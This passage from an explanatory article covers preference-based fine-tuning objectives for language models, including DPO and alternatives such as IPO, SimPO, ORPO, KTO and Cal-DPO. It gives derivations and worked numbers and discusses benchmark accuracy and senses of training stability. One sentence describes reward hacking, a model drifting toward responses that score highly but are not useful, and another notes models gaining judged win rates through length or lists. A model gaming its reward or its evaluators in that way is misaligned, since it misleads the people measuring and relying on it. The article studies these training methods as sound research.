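# Stability and accuracy of preference-based fine-tuning objectives for instruction-tuned language models

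## How does fine-tuning on preferences work, and what are accuracy and stability here?

Given a prompt and the response so far, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software draws one token at a time from these probabilities until the response is complete. Developers first train the model on a vast body of documents, a stage called pre-training. This makes it good at continuing documents, but not necessarily at answering requests.

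Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) closes much of the gap. Developers gather prompts with good example responses and train the model to imitate them. The probability that the model gives to a whole response y after a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. SFT minimises −log π(y | x) over the examples, which pushes up the probability of each example response. The resulting instruction-tuned model answers a request for a summary with a summary instead of continuing the request.

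Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that SFT trains a model on correct responses but does nothing about incorrect ones. Most requests also have many acceptable answers of very different quality, and people usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write the ideal one. So developers often follow SFT with training on preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled preferred (the winner) and one rejected (the loser). The labels come from people or another language model.

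The objective is the loss function that training minimises. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known objective for preference pairs, and researchers have since proposed dozens of alternatives, often claiming higher benchmark scores or steadier training. Judging these claims requires knowing how the loss changes a model's probabilities and what people measure when they report a score or call a method stable.

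### Rewards and the Bradley-Terry model

A label records which response won and nothing more. To get from labels to something that training can maximise, researchers assume that each response has a hidden numerical quality, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of winning depends on the two rewards. The standard version of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

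$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here y_w is the winner, y_l is the loser, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it, and DPO relies on this property.

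Before DPO, the usual way to use preference pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After SFT, developers sample pairs of responses from the model, ask people to choose between them, and fit a separate reward model by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). They then train the language model to write responses that get a high reward, while holding it near a reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. The RLHF objective is

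$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio of responses drawn from the model being trained. A response's log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under that model to its probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the model being trained puts more probability on responses that are rare under the reference. The factor β controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

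The penalty is necessary because the reward model is only an estimate of what people want. Without the penalty, Xiao and colleagues explain, the language model might drift towards responses that score highly but are neither useful nor diverse, which researchers call reward hacking.

RLHF is also complex to run. With PPO, the most common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, developers have to load four models: the one being trained, the reference model, the reward model, and a "critic" that estimates future reward. They also have to tune the settings carefully. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) described RLHF as "complex and often unstable" and proposed DPO as a remedy.

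### Deriving DPO

The RLHF objective can be solved exactly on paper, and the solution can be used to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert explains the argument line by line in *Lecture 6* of an online course on RLHF and post-training.

Fix one prompt x. Since the KL divergence is an average log-ratio, the quantity to maximise is the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the model's own responses. Write u(y) for the product π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β). Dividing by −β then turns the problem into a minimisation:

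$$\min_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log u(y)\big]$$

That is nearly a KL divergence between π and u. The trouble is that u doesn't sum to one over all responses, so it isn't a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum, the normaliser Z(x) = Σ u(y), repairs this. Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, but not on π, so bringing it in shifts the objective by a constant and leaves the best π unchanged. What remains is a true KL divergence. It can't be negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The optimum is therefore

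$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal model's probabilities are the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and then rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference model gives each 50%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the optimal model gives the better response a probability of 73%. With β = 0.1, which penalizes departures from the reference model less, the better response gets 99.995%.

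Nobody can compute this optimum directly for a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. The way round is to run the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The reward of a response is β times its log-ratio under the optimal model, plus a normaliser term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of the two responses in a preference pair. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the normaliser term cancels.

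All that is left is to put the model in training, π_θ, in the place of the unknown optimum and to fit it to the labels by maximum likelihood, that is, by making the observed choices as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(x,y_w)-\beta\,\rho(x,y_l)\big)\big],\qquad \rho(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

In DPO, a response's score is β times its log-ratio ρ, and the margin is the winner's score minus the loser's. The loss is −log σ(margin). Computing it takes four numbers per pair, the log-probabilities of two responses under two models. The code in Lambert's lecture is four lines long.

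The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF share an optimum if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and training recovers the right probabilities for responses in general. But real datasets usually contain only two of the vast number of possible responses to each prompt. The KL penalty that motivated the derivation also doesn't appear explicitly in the DPO loss. The loss never measures how far the model has moved on its own responses, and β only multiplies the log-ratios. Lambert describes DPO's final distance from the reference model as static, because the dataset and β determine it in advance, whereas online reinforcement learning applies the penalty to each new batch of samples.

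### The gradient and a worked pair

Training changes the model's parameters in small steps against the gradient of the loss. For DPO the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The bracketed difference gives the direction of the step, towards a higher probability for the winner and a lower one for the loser. The factor σ(−margin), which Lambert labels "how wrong", weights each pair's contribution. It equals the probability that the model, read as a Bradley-Terry reward model, gives to the opposite of the label. The weight is close to 1 when the loser scores far above the winner and close to 0 when the winner is far ahead, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still orders badly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version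 of the method without this weight could make the model's output degenerate.

For example, with β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, a pair partway through training might have log-ratios of +2 for the winner and −3 for the loser. The trained model is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the winner, and about a twentieth as likely to produce the loser. Multiplying the log-ratios by β gives scores of 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474, and the gradient weight is σ(−0.5) = 0.378.

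When training starts, the trained model and the reference model are the same, so every log-ratio is zero, every pair has a loss of 0.693, and every weight is 0.5. In the example, the odds between the two responses have since shifted by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, but the weight has only fallen to 0.378. With β = 0.1, the pair continues to affect the model for a long time, and its weight falls to 0.05 only when the two log-ratios differ by about 29. With β = 0.5, the log-ratios in the example would already give a margin of 2.5, a loss of 0.079 and a weight of 0.076, and the pair would have almost stopped contributing to the gradient. A larger β therefore restrains the model by making the gradient fade sooner, while the model is still close to the reference.

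If the annotator had chosen the other response, the margin would be −0.5, the loss 0.974 and the weight 0.622. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss as +2 and −3, but the preferred response would then be less probable than before training.

DPO took a few months to catch on. According to Lambert, people found the data and settings that made it work around the autumn of 2023, and open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then prompted a wave of research. DPO is now one of several interchangeable optimisers in pipelines that run many rounds of feedback and training.

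### Accuracy: known answers and model judges

Researchers use "accuracy" for two quantities. One is the share of preference pairs with a positive margin, which software can report during training. The other is the finished model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule. Researchers who claim that one objective beats another nearly always mean on benchmarks, which is the right comparison because ranking two given texts is a different skill from writing a good one.

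Some benchmarks have known answers. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems, each with a single numerical answer, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. Preference data for chat assistants are seldom meant to improve arithmetic, so GSM8K is useful mainly for checking the side effects of fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues describe an "alignment tax", in which a model improves on the preference objective but becomes worse than the SFT model at other tasks.

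MixEval-Hard covers a wider range of questions. In *MixEval*, Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) extracted about two million real user queries from a web crawl, matched them to the most similar questions in existing benchmarks, including GSM8K, and kept the known answers. The hard version has 1,000 questions, sampled to favor those that models got wrong. A language model helps with grading, but only to identify which option a response chose or to mark a free-form response against the known answer. In 2024, GPT-4o led with 64.7%, and Llama 3 8B Instruct, which is close in size to the models in many studies of preference objectives, scored 45.6%.

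*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions to the letter. Its 541 prompts contain 25 kinds of instruction that a short program can check, such as writing more than 400 words, using no commas or answering in JSON. The strict criterion checks the response as it stands. The loose criterion also accepts a response that passes after the program strips the formatting marks, the first line or the last line. This allows a correct answer that opens with "Sure, here it is:" to pass, but it can also accept one that broke a word limit. IFEval reports four scores, which are the percentage of single instructions followed and the percentage of prompts on which the model followed all of them, each under both criteria.

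GPT-4 scored from 76.9% to 85.4% in the original test, depending on which of the four measures is used. The main figure reported is usually the average of all four, as in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026). Newer tests such as IFBench, which *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) lists among the successors, use more varied constraints.

None of these tests can grade an essay or a piece of advice. For open-ended requests, researchers use a strong language model as a judge to compare the tested model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model. The score is a win rate, the share of comparisons the tested model wins. It depends on both the baseline and the judge, so a 30% win rate is not comparable to a score of 30% on GSM8K.

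AlpacaEval 2 works this way on 805 instructions, with a version of GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. The judge outputs a probability that the tested model's response is better, and the win rate is the average of those probabilities. The raw win rate is biased towards longer responses. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and the baseline model's win rate against its own standard responses ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending only on that instruction.

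The correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences with three terms: which model wrote the response, how the two responses differ in length, and how hard the instruction is. Setting the length term to zero then gives the corrected win rate. Under the same concise and verbose prompts, the baseline model's corrected win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the responses of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The models that fell furthest in the corrected ranking were open models trained with RLHF, as one would expect if preference training had made them long-winded. The correction deals only with length, so a model can still gain from other features that judges respond to, such as lists.

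Arena-Hard uses fewer and harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, had GPT-4 Turbo rate them for qualities such as specificity and domain knowledge, and sampled 500 from the highest-rated topics. The judge works out its own solution before rating the two responses on a five-point scale, once in each order so that neither benefits from coming first. A Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies DPO, converts the 1,000 judgments into a win rate against the baseline. Ni and colleagues found that the prompts are heavily skewed towards technical subjects, so a model that improves at casual conversation may score little better on Arena-Hard.

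Tests with known answers are easy to reproduce, and their scores are hard to raise through a pleasing style, but they cover only tasks that can be marked right or wrong. Judged tests cover what preference training is mostly meant to improve, though their scores depend partly on the judge's tastes. Gains on both kinds of test are therefore much stronger evidence that an objective is an improvement than gains on judged tests alone.

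### Four senses of stability

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO as more stable than reinforcement learning. Most later objectives are equally simple losses on fixed data, so "more stable than RLHF" no longer distinguishes them from one another. Researchers who call a new loss stable may mean any of four properties.

Seed spread is how much the final score varies across runs of the same recipe with different seeds. A seed is the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the data. If a recipe's scores vary by two points from seed to seed, a one-point lead in a single run doesn't show that the recipe is better.

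Benchmark error bars measure the uncertainty in testing one trained model, not seed spread, which is how much the results would vary if someone trained the model again with different seeds. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) report in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that one DPO model had a raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 20.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.18 points, and an Arena-Hard win rate of 17.5%, give or take 1.8 points. At a 20% win rate, a test of 805 instructions has a sampling error of up to about 1.4 points, so the AlpacaEval standard deviation is about what the finite test alone would produce. The Arena-Hard interval comes from resampling the judgments on one finished model's responses.

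Checkpoint spread describes how the score varies between checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during a single training run. The score may rise smoothly from one checkpoint to the next or jump about. Li and colleagues give checkpoints of the same run as an example of models too similar for a benchmark to separate easily. When scores fluctuate, reporting the best checkpoint also makes the model look better than it is. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent measurement error of one point, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 points above the true level.

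Sensitivity to settings is how much the result depends on choices the developer makes before training, especially β and the learning rate (the size of each training step). An objective that works only in a narrow range takes more tuning and is easy to compare unfairly with others. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for every objective. Adding a β to ASFT, an alternative to DPO, and tuning it raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 8.27 points, which is often more than the difference between rival objectives.

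The last sense of stability is whether the objective controls how the probability of each response changes. DPO constrains only the margin between the preferred and rejected responses. That margin can grow because the preferred response becomes more probable, because the rejected one becomes less probable, or because both become less probable and the rejected one falls faster. The loss is the same in all three cases if the margin is the same. A run can therefore have a steady loss curve, and even similar benchmark scores across seeds, while the responses that annotators preferred become less likely.

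## How do the alternative objectives differ from DPO?

DPO gives each response a score, subtracts the loser's score from the winner's, and applies −log σ to the difference. Most alternatives keep that outline but differ on four points. An objective can be pairwise, comparing the two responses, or pointwise, pushing each response's score up or down separately. It can measure probabilities against a reference model or use only the trained model's own. It can use a response's total log-probability or divide that total by the response's length in tokens. It can also include an SFT term, which raises the winner's probability directly.

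In the table, ρ is a response's log-ratio, and h = ρ_w − ρ_l is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. The symbol ℓ is the log-probability of a whole response under the trained model, and a is ℓ divided by the response's token count. The other symbols are explained below.

| Objective | Loss for one pair | Type | Reference model | Length-normalised | SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βh) | pairwise | yes | no | no |
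| IPO | (h − 1/(2β))² | pairwise | yes | no | no |
| CPO | −log σ(βℓ_w − βℓ_l) − ℓ_w | pairwise | no | no | yes |
| SimPO | −log σ(βa_w − βa_l − γ) | pairwise | no | yes | no |
| ORPO | −a_w − λ log σ(log odds_w − log odds_l) | pairwise, plus SFT | no | yes | yes |
| KTO | λ_D[1 − σ(β(ρ_w − z₀))] + λ_U[1 − σ(β(z₀ − ρ_l))] | pointwise | yes | no | no |
| NCA | −log σ(βρ_w) − ½ log σ(−βρ_w) − ½ log σ(−βρ_l) | pointwise | yes | no | no |
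| Cal-DPO | −log σ(h) + (ρ_w − 1/(2β))² + (ρ_l + 1/(2β))² | both | yes | no | no |
| ASFT | −(1 + β)ℓ_w − β log(1 − π_l) | pointwise | no | not as published | yes |

Three of the four objectives without a reference model have an SFT term to hold the model near sensible text. SimPO has neither.

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, propose a broader classification by preference model, type of regularisation, and whether the data come from the model during training. They also describe KTO, SimPO and ORPO as special cases of a single function of the DPO margin. That function covers DPO and IPO but not the other three, because KTO scores responses separately, ORPO includes an SFT term, and SimPO uses a different margin.

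### IPO and labels that never vary

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is a response to a theoretical problem with DPO. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from an objective that covers several methods:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

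Here p* is the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′, μ is the distribution of comparison responses, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), this objective has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO.

With that choice, Ψ has no upper limit. Raising a preference probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to Ψ, slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90%. If annotators always prefer response A to response B, the Bradley-Terry model can fit this only with an infinite difference in reward. Dividing that difference by β leaves it infinite, so the optimal model never produces B, whatever the value of β. The DPO loss, −log σ(βh), keeps falling as the gap h grows and never reaches a minimum.

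Annotators are rarely unanimous, but a pair with only one label always looks unanimous. Suppose 80% of annotators would choose A. With enough labels, DPO's optimal margin would be log 4, or 1.39, which means a log-ratio gap of 13.9 when β = 0.1. With one label, the observed preference is 100% and the optimal gap is infinite. Even with three independent labels, there is a 51% chance that all three annotators choose A, which also makes the optimal gap infinite.

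RLHF has the same problem in theory. Azar and colleagues argue that it is less severe in practice because reward models underfit, which keeps the rewards finite and the KL penalty partly effective. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection, though developers can still stop training early.

IPO instead uses Ψ(q) = q, which can't exceed 1. The resulting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\rho_w-\rho_l-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}\right]$$

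The target of 1/(2β) comes from counting each pair in both orders. The target gap is 1/β with the winner first and 0 with the loser first. The average of the two squared errors is smallest when the gap is halfway between these two values.

For the pair from the previous section, with β = 0.1 and log-ratios of +2 and −3, the gap is 5. This equals IPO's target, so IPO's loss and gradient are both zero, while DPO still pushes the responses apart with a weight of 0.378. If the gap grows to 8, IPO pulls it back towards 5, while DPO continues to widen it with a weight of 0.31.

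β regains its role as a result. Suppose the reference model gives A and B 50% each and annotators always choose A. The optimal IPO model produces A with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 99.3% for β = 0.1 and 62% for β = 1. The optimal DPO model produces A 100% of the time in both cases.

Azar and colleagues tested this on toy problems with three actions and no language model. In one, the data contained each pair of actions once and ranked them consistently. Over 18,000 training steps and ten seeds, DPO converged for every β on always choosing the top action, while IPO stayed closer to the reference when β was larger. This confirms the argument about the optimum, but it doesn't show how close a language model gets to that optimum in a normal run. With β = 0.1, DPO's weight shrinks slowly, and a short run may end well before the gap becomes extreme.

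The stability that Azar and colleagues claim for IPO is control over how far the probabilities move from the reference model. IPO provides only part of this control, because it fixes the gap between the two log-ratios but not their individual values. With a target gap of 5, log-ratios of −10 and −15 also give a loss of zero, even though both responses have become much less likely than under the reference model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this objection, and Azar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the solution isn't unique when the data don't cover every possible response.

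The target also does not depend on how the reference model ranked the pair. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a model can reach zero IPO loss and still assign the loser a higher probability. For example, if the loser starts out e⁸ (about 3,000) times as probable as the winner, a target gap of 5 leaves it e³ (about 20) times as probable. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that every pair gets the same target, whether the winner is slightly or vastly better.

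Published formulas use different conventions, so they can't always be compared directly. Raheja and Pochhi give IPO a target of 1 for the margin βh, but the derivation by Azar and colleagues gives ½. Using the target of 1 would double the target gap in the example to 10. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) puts 1/β in front of the KL penalty, so a larger β weakens the penalty in that paper.

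### Dropping the reference model

Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) came from machine translation. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to train a model to reject translations that were good but slightly flawed, such as those that left out a detail. SFT can't teach this because it only imitates human translations, which are themselves imperfect. One automatic evaluator scored an existing 13-billion-parameter model's translations into English above the human references 73% of the time. For each source sentence, Xu and colleagues automatically scored that model's translation, GPT-4's and the human one, then used the highest-scoring as the preferred translation and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

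They considered DPO wasteful for this purpose because keeping and running a second model doubles the memory and time required. (Developers can avoid much of that cost by computing the reference probabilities once, before training.) If the reference model gave every response the same probability, its two terms in the DPO loss would cancel. CPO makes that substitution and adds an SFT term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)+\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

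Xu and colleagues prove that the first part of the loss is, up to a constant, an upper bound on the DPO loss for a reference model that perfectly matches the distribution of preferred responses. Minimising the first part therefore also limits that DPO loss, but DPO normally uses the SFT model as its reference. The SFT term comes from a constraint that keeps the trained model near the preferred data. The paper's main claims are about computational efficiency and translation quality, and only the SFT term addresses stability, by limiting drift.

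Removing the reference model exposes the loss to differences in response length. Every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1, so longer responses are usually less probable. Consider a 100-token winner with a log-probability of −80 and a 50-token loser with a log-probability of −50. The winner has the higher average log-probability per token, at −0.8 against −1.0. With β = 0.1, however, CPO scores the winner −8 and the loser −5, so the margin is −3 and the pair gets a weight of 0.95, as if the model had ranked it badly wrong. DPO would give this pair a margin of zero at the start of training, because the reference model assigns the same two log-probabilities and they cancel.

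Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) uses the average instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w-a_l)-\gamma\big)\big]$$

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) bases its training score on a, which, as in the table, is a response's log-probability divided by its length in tokens. It uses no reference model, so the score roughly matches the quantity that guides the model when it generates text. DPO can give the winner a higher score even when the model assigns the loser a higher probability. In the paper's experiments, the winner had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs after DPO training. SimPO without length normalisation produced longer but worse responses in those experiments.

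The target margin γ is the amount by which the winner's score must exceed the loser's before the pair's weight falls below 0.5. With β = 2, the scores in the example are −1.6 and −2.0, a difference of 0.4, so the weight is 0.40 if γ = 0 and 0.65 if γ = 1. Meng and colleagues recommend a γ of 0.5 to 1.5 and a β of 2 to 2.5. This β is far above DPO's usual 0.1 because averages are much smaller than totals. As they raised γ, response quality first improved and then got worse.

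Although γ is called a target margin, SimPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows past it, whereas IPO's loss rises once the margin passes its target. When SimPO's margin equals γ, the gradient weight is still 0.5. SimPO therefore doesn't solve the problem of labels that never vary. An average log-probability can't rise above zero, so the margin can grow without limit only if the rejected response becomes ever less probable.

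Meng and colleagues present SimPO as simpler and more effective than DPO and report that it doesn't make responses much longer. Nothing in SimPO's loss keeps the model near its starting point, so they rely on a small learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of language models. Under those conditions, they measured a low KL divergence from the starting model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO when training is aggressive, but gives no measurements.

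Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) removes the separate SFT stage as well. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, trained a small model on preferred responses only and saw the probability of the rejected responses rise alongside them. Both kinds of response are in the same conversational style, and SFT has no term that penalises the worse one. ORPO adds a mild penalty to ordinary SFT:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)\right]$$

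Here p is the exponential of the average log-probability, a typical probability per token, and p/(1 − p) is the odds. In the example, p is 0.449 for the winner and 0.368 for the loser, so the odds are 0.816 and 0.582. The ratio of the odds is 1.40, while the ratio of the probabilities is 1.22. The preference term is 0.54 and the SFT term is 0.8. Hong and colleagues set λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their main models, so the SFT term dominates the loss.

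Hong and colleagues argue that the odds ratio makes training more stable because it suppresses the rejected response less than a probability ratio would. They consider stronger suppression risky while the model is still learning the style of the responses. Odds respond more strongly than probabilities to the same change, so a smaller difference between the two responses is enough to lower the loss. The gradient also contains a factor of 1/(1 − p) for each response, where p is the response's probability. Hong and colleagues write that this factor amplifies the gradient when p is low, but it is largest when p is high.

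*ORPO: Monolithic Preference Optimization without Reference Model* reports that Llama 2 produced outputs that couldn't be evaluated after one epoch of SFT (a single pass through the data) and three of DPO, while ORPO worked. This is weak evidence against DPO, since other developers had already used it to train Llama 2 successfully for the Tülu 2 models. The failure may have come from the settings or the small amount of SFT.

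### Scoring each response separately

Every pairwise loss needs two responses to the same prompt. Users of a chat assistant are more likely to leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from such labels. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. For a response with log-ratio ρ, the loss is

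$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(\rho-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if the response is good}\\[2pt]\lambda_U\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\rho)\big)\big] & \text{if it is bad}\end{cases}$$

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. A good response reduces the loss only to the extent that its log-ratio exceeds z₀, so raising the probability of good responses achieves little if it also increases the divergence. Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling from the model at every step. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead estimate it by matching each prompt in a small batch with another prompt's response, averaging the log-ratios, and replacing a negative average with zero. They treat z₀ as a constant when computing the gradient.

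The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad responses. With ten bad responses for every good one, the recommended setting is λ_U = 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good responses from a dataset and adjusted the weights. The resulting 7-billion-parameter Llama model was still better than one trained with DPO on the full data, as judged by GPT-4. KTO can also use preference pairs by treating every winner as good and every loser as bad, an assumption Ethayarajh and colleagues call naive.

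KTO's claimed stability advantage is that it tolerates unbalanced data and wrong labels. It tolerates wrong labels because its loss flattens out at both ends. With β = 0.1 and z₀ = 0, a response labelled good with a log-ratio of −40 gets a gradient weight of 0.018, compared with a maximum of 0.25 at a log-ratio of zero. DPO gives a weight of 0.98 to a pair whose log-ratio gap is −40. Ignoring such an example is useful if its label is wrong, but if the label is correct and the example is merely difficult, KTO fails to learn from it. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this could cause underfitting.

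KTO's best learning rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's, so comparing the two at DPO's rate puts KTO at a disadvantage. If KTO's rate is too high, the scores of good and bad responses both fall, so a pointwise loss doesn't guarantee that good responses become more probable.

Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) and Cal-DPO both aim to stop the winner's probability from falling, the stability problem that pairwise losses don't solve. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He et al., 2024) derives NCA from the task of guessing whether a response came from the reference model or the ideal model. If the trained model replaces the ideal one, the probability that a response came from the trained model is σ(βρ), which depends on the response's own log-ratio and not on a comparison with another response.

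With preference pairs, the NCA loss has one term that raises the winner's score and a half-weight term for each response, including the winner, that lowers that response's score. The terms acting on the winner balance when σ(βρ_w) = 2/3, which means a score βρ_w of log 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, the log-ratio ρ_w is then 6.9. The loss raises the winner's score below this level and lowers it above. The loser's score has no balance point, so the loss keeps lowering it, but more weakly as it falls.

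Two cases from the previous section show how NCA differs from DPO. The winner and loser have log-ratios of +2 and −3 in the first case and −1 and −6 in the second, and the DPO loss is the same in both. NCA pushes the winner up with a weight of 0.18 in the first case and 0.29 in the second, where the winner has become less probable than it was under the reference model. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the winner's probability fell under DPO but not under NCA.

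*Cal-DPO*, by Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), keeps a pairwise term and adds a fixed target for each response. The full method is called calibrated direct preference optimisation, and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cal-DPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\sigma(\rho_w-\rho_l)+\Big(\rho_w-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(\rho_l+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\right]$$

When the data contain no actual rewards, Cal-DPO assigns a true reward of ½ to every winner and −½ to every loser. With β = 0.1, the resulting targets are log-ratios of +5 and −5, a gap twice as large as IPO's target. The squared terms give a loss of 13 for log-ratios of +2 and −3 and a loss of 37 for −1 and −6. The pairwise term adds only 0.007 in either case, so for these pairs Cal-DPO is almost entirely a pointwise regression.

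The targets encourage the model to make winners more probable and losers less probable than under the reference model. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues write that the targets ensure this, but a model may be unable to meet them for thousands of pairs at once. In their run on UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, winners' log-ratios stayed positive under Cal-DPO and fell below zero under DPO. Cal-DPO adds no new settings to tune, but it inherits IPO's assumption that every winner is better by the same amount.

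Aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) drops the reference model too. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ASFT*, combine SFT with a preference term that uses the odds of each response on its own:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}-\beta\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\pi_w}{1-\pi_w}\Big)-\beta\log\sigma\Big(-\log\frac{\pi_l}{1-\pi_l}\Big)\right]$$

Here π_w and π_l are the probabilities of the winning and losing responses under the trained model. Because the logistic function inverts the log-odds transform, the winner's preference term simplifies to −log π_w, which is a second SFT term. The loser's term simplifies to −log(1 − π_l), which penalises the model for giving the loser a high probability.

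Wang and colleagues claim that ASFT balances the winning and losing responses better than DPO and depends less on the starting model. They compare how steeply each loss changes with the responses' probabilities, π_w and π_l. For a Bradley-Terry loss, the slope for the loser is π_w/π_l times the slope for the winner. If the winner has a probability of 0.4 and the loser 0.1, the loss is four times as sensitive to the loser, so they expect the loser's probability to fall faster than the winner's rises. For ASFT's preference term, the slopes are 1/π_w and 1/(1 − π_l), which don't have this bias.

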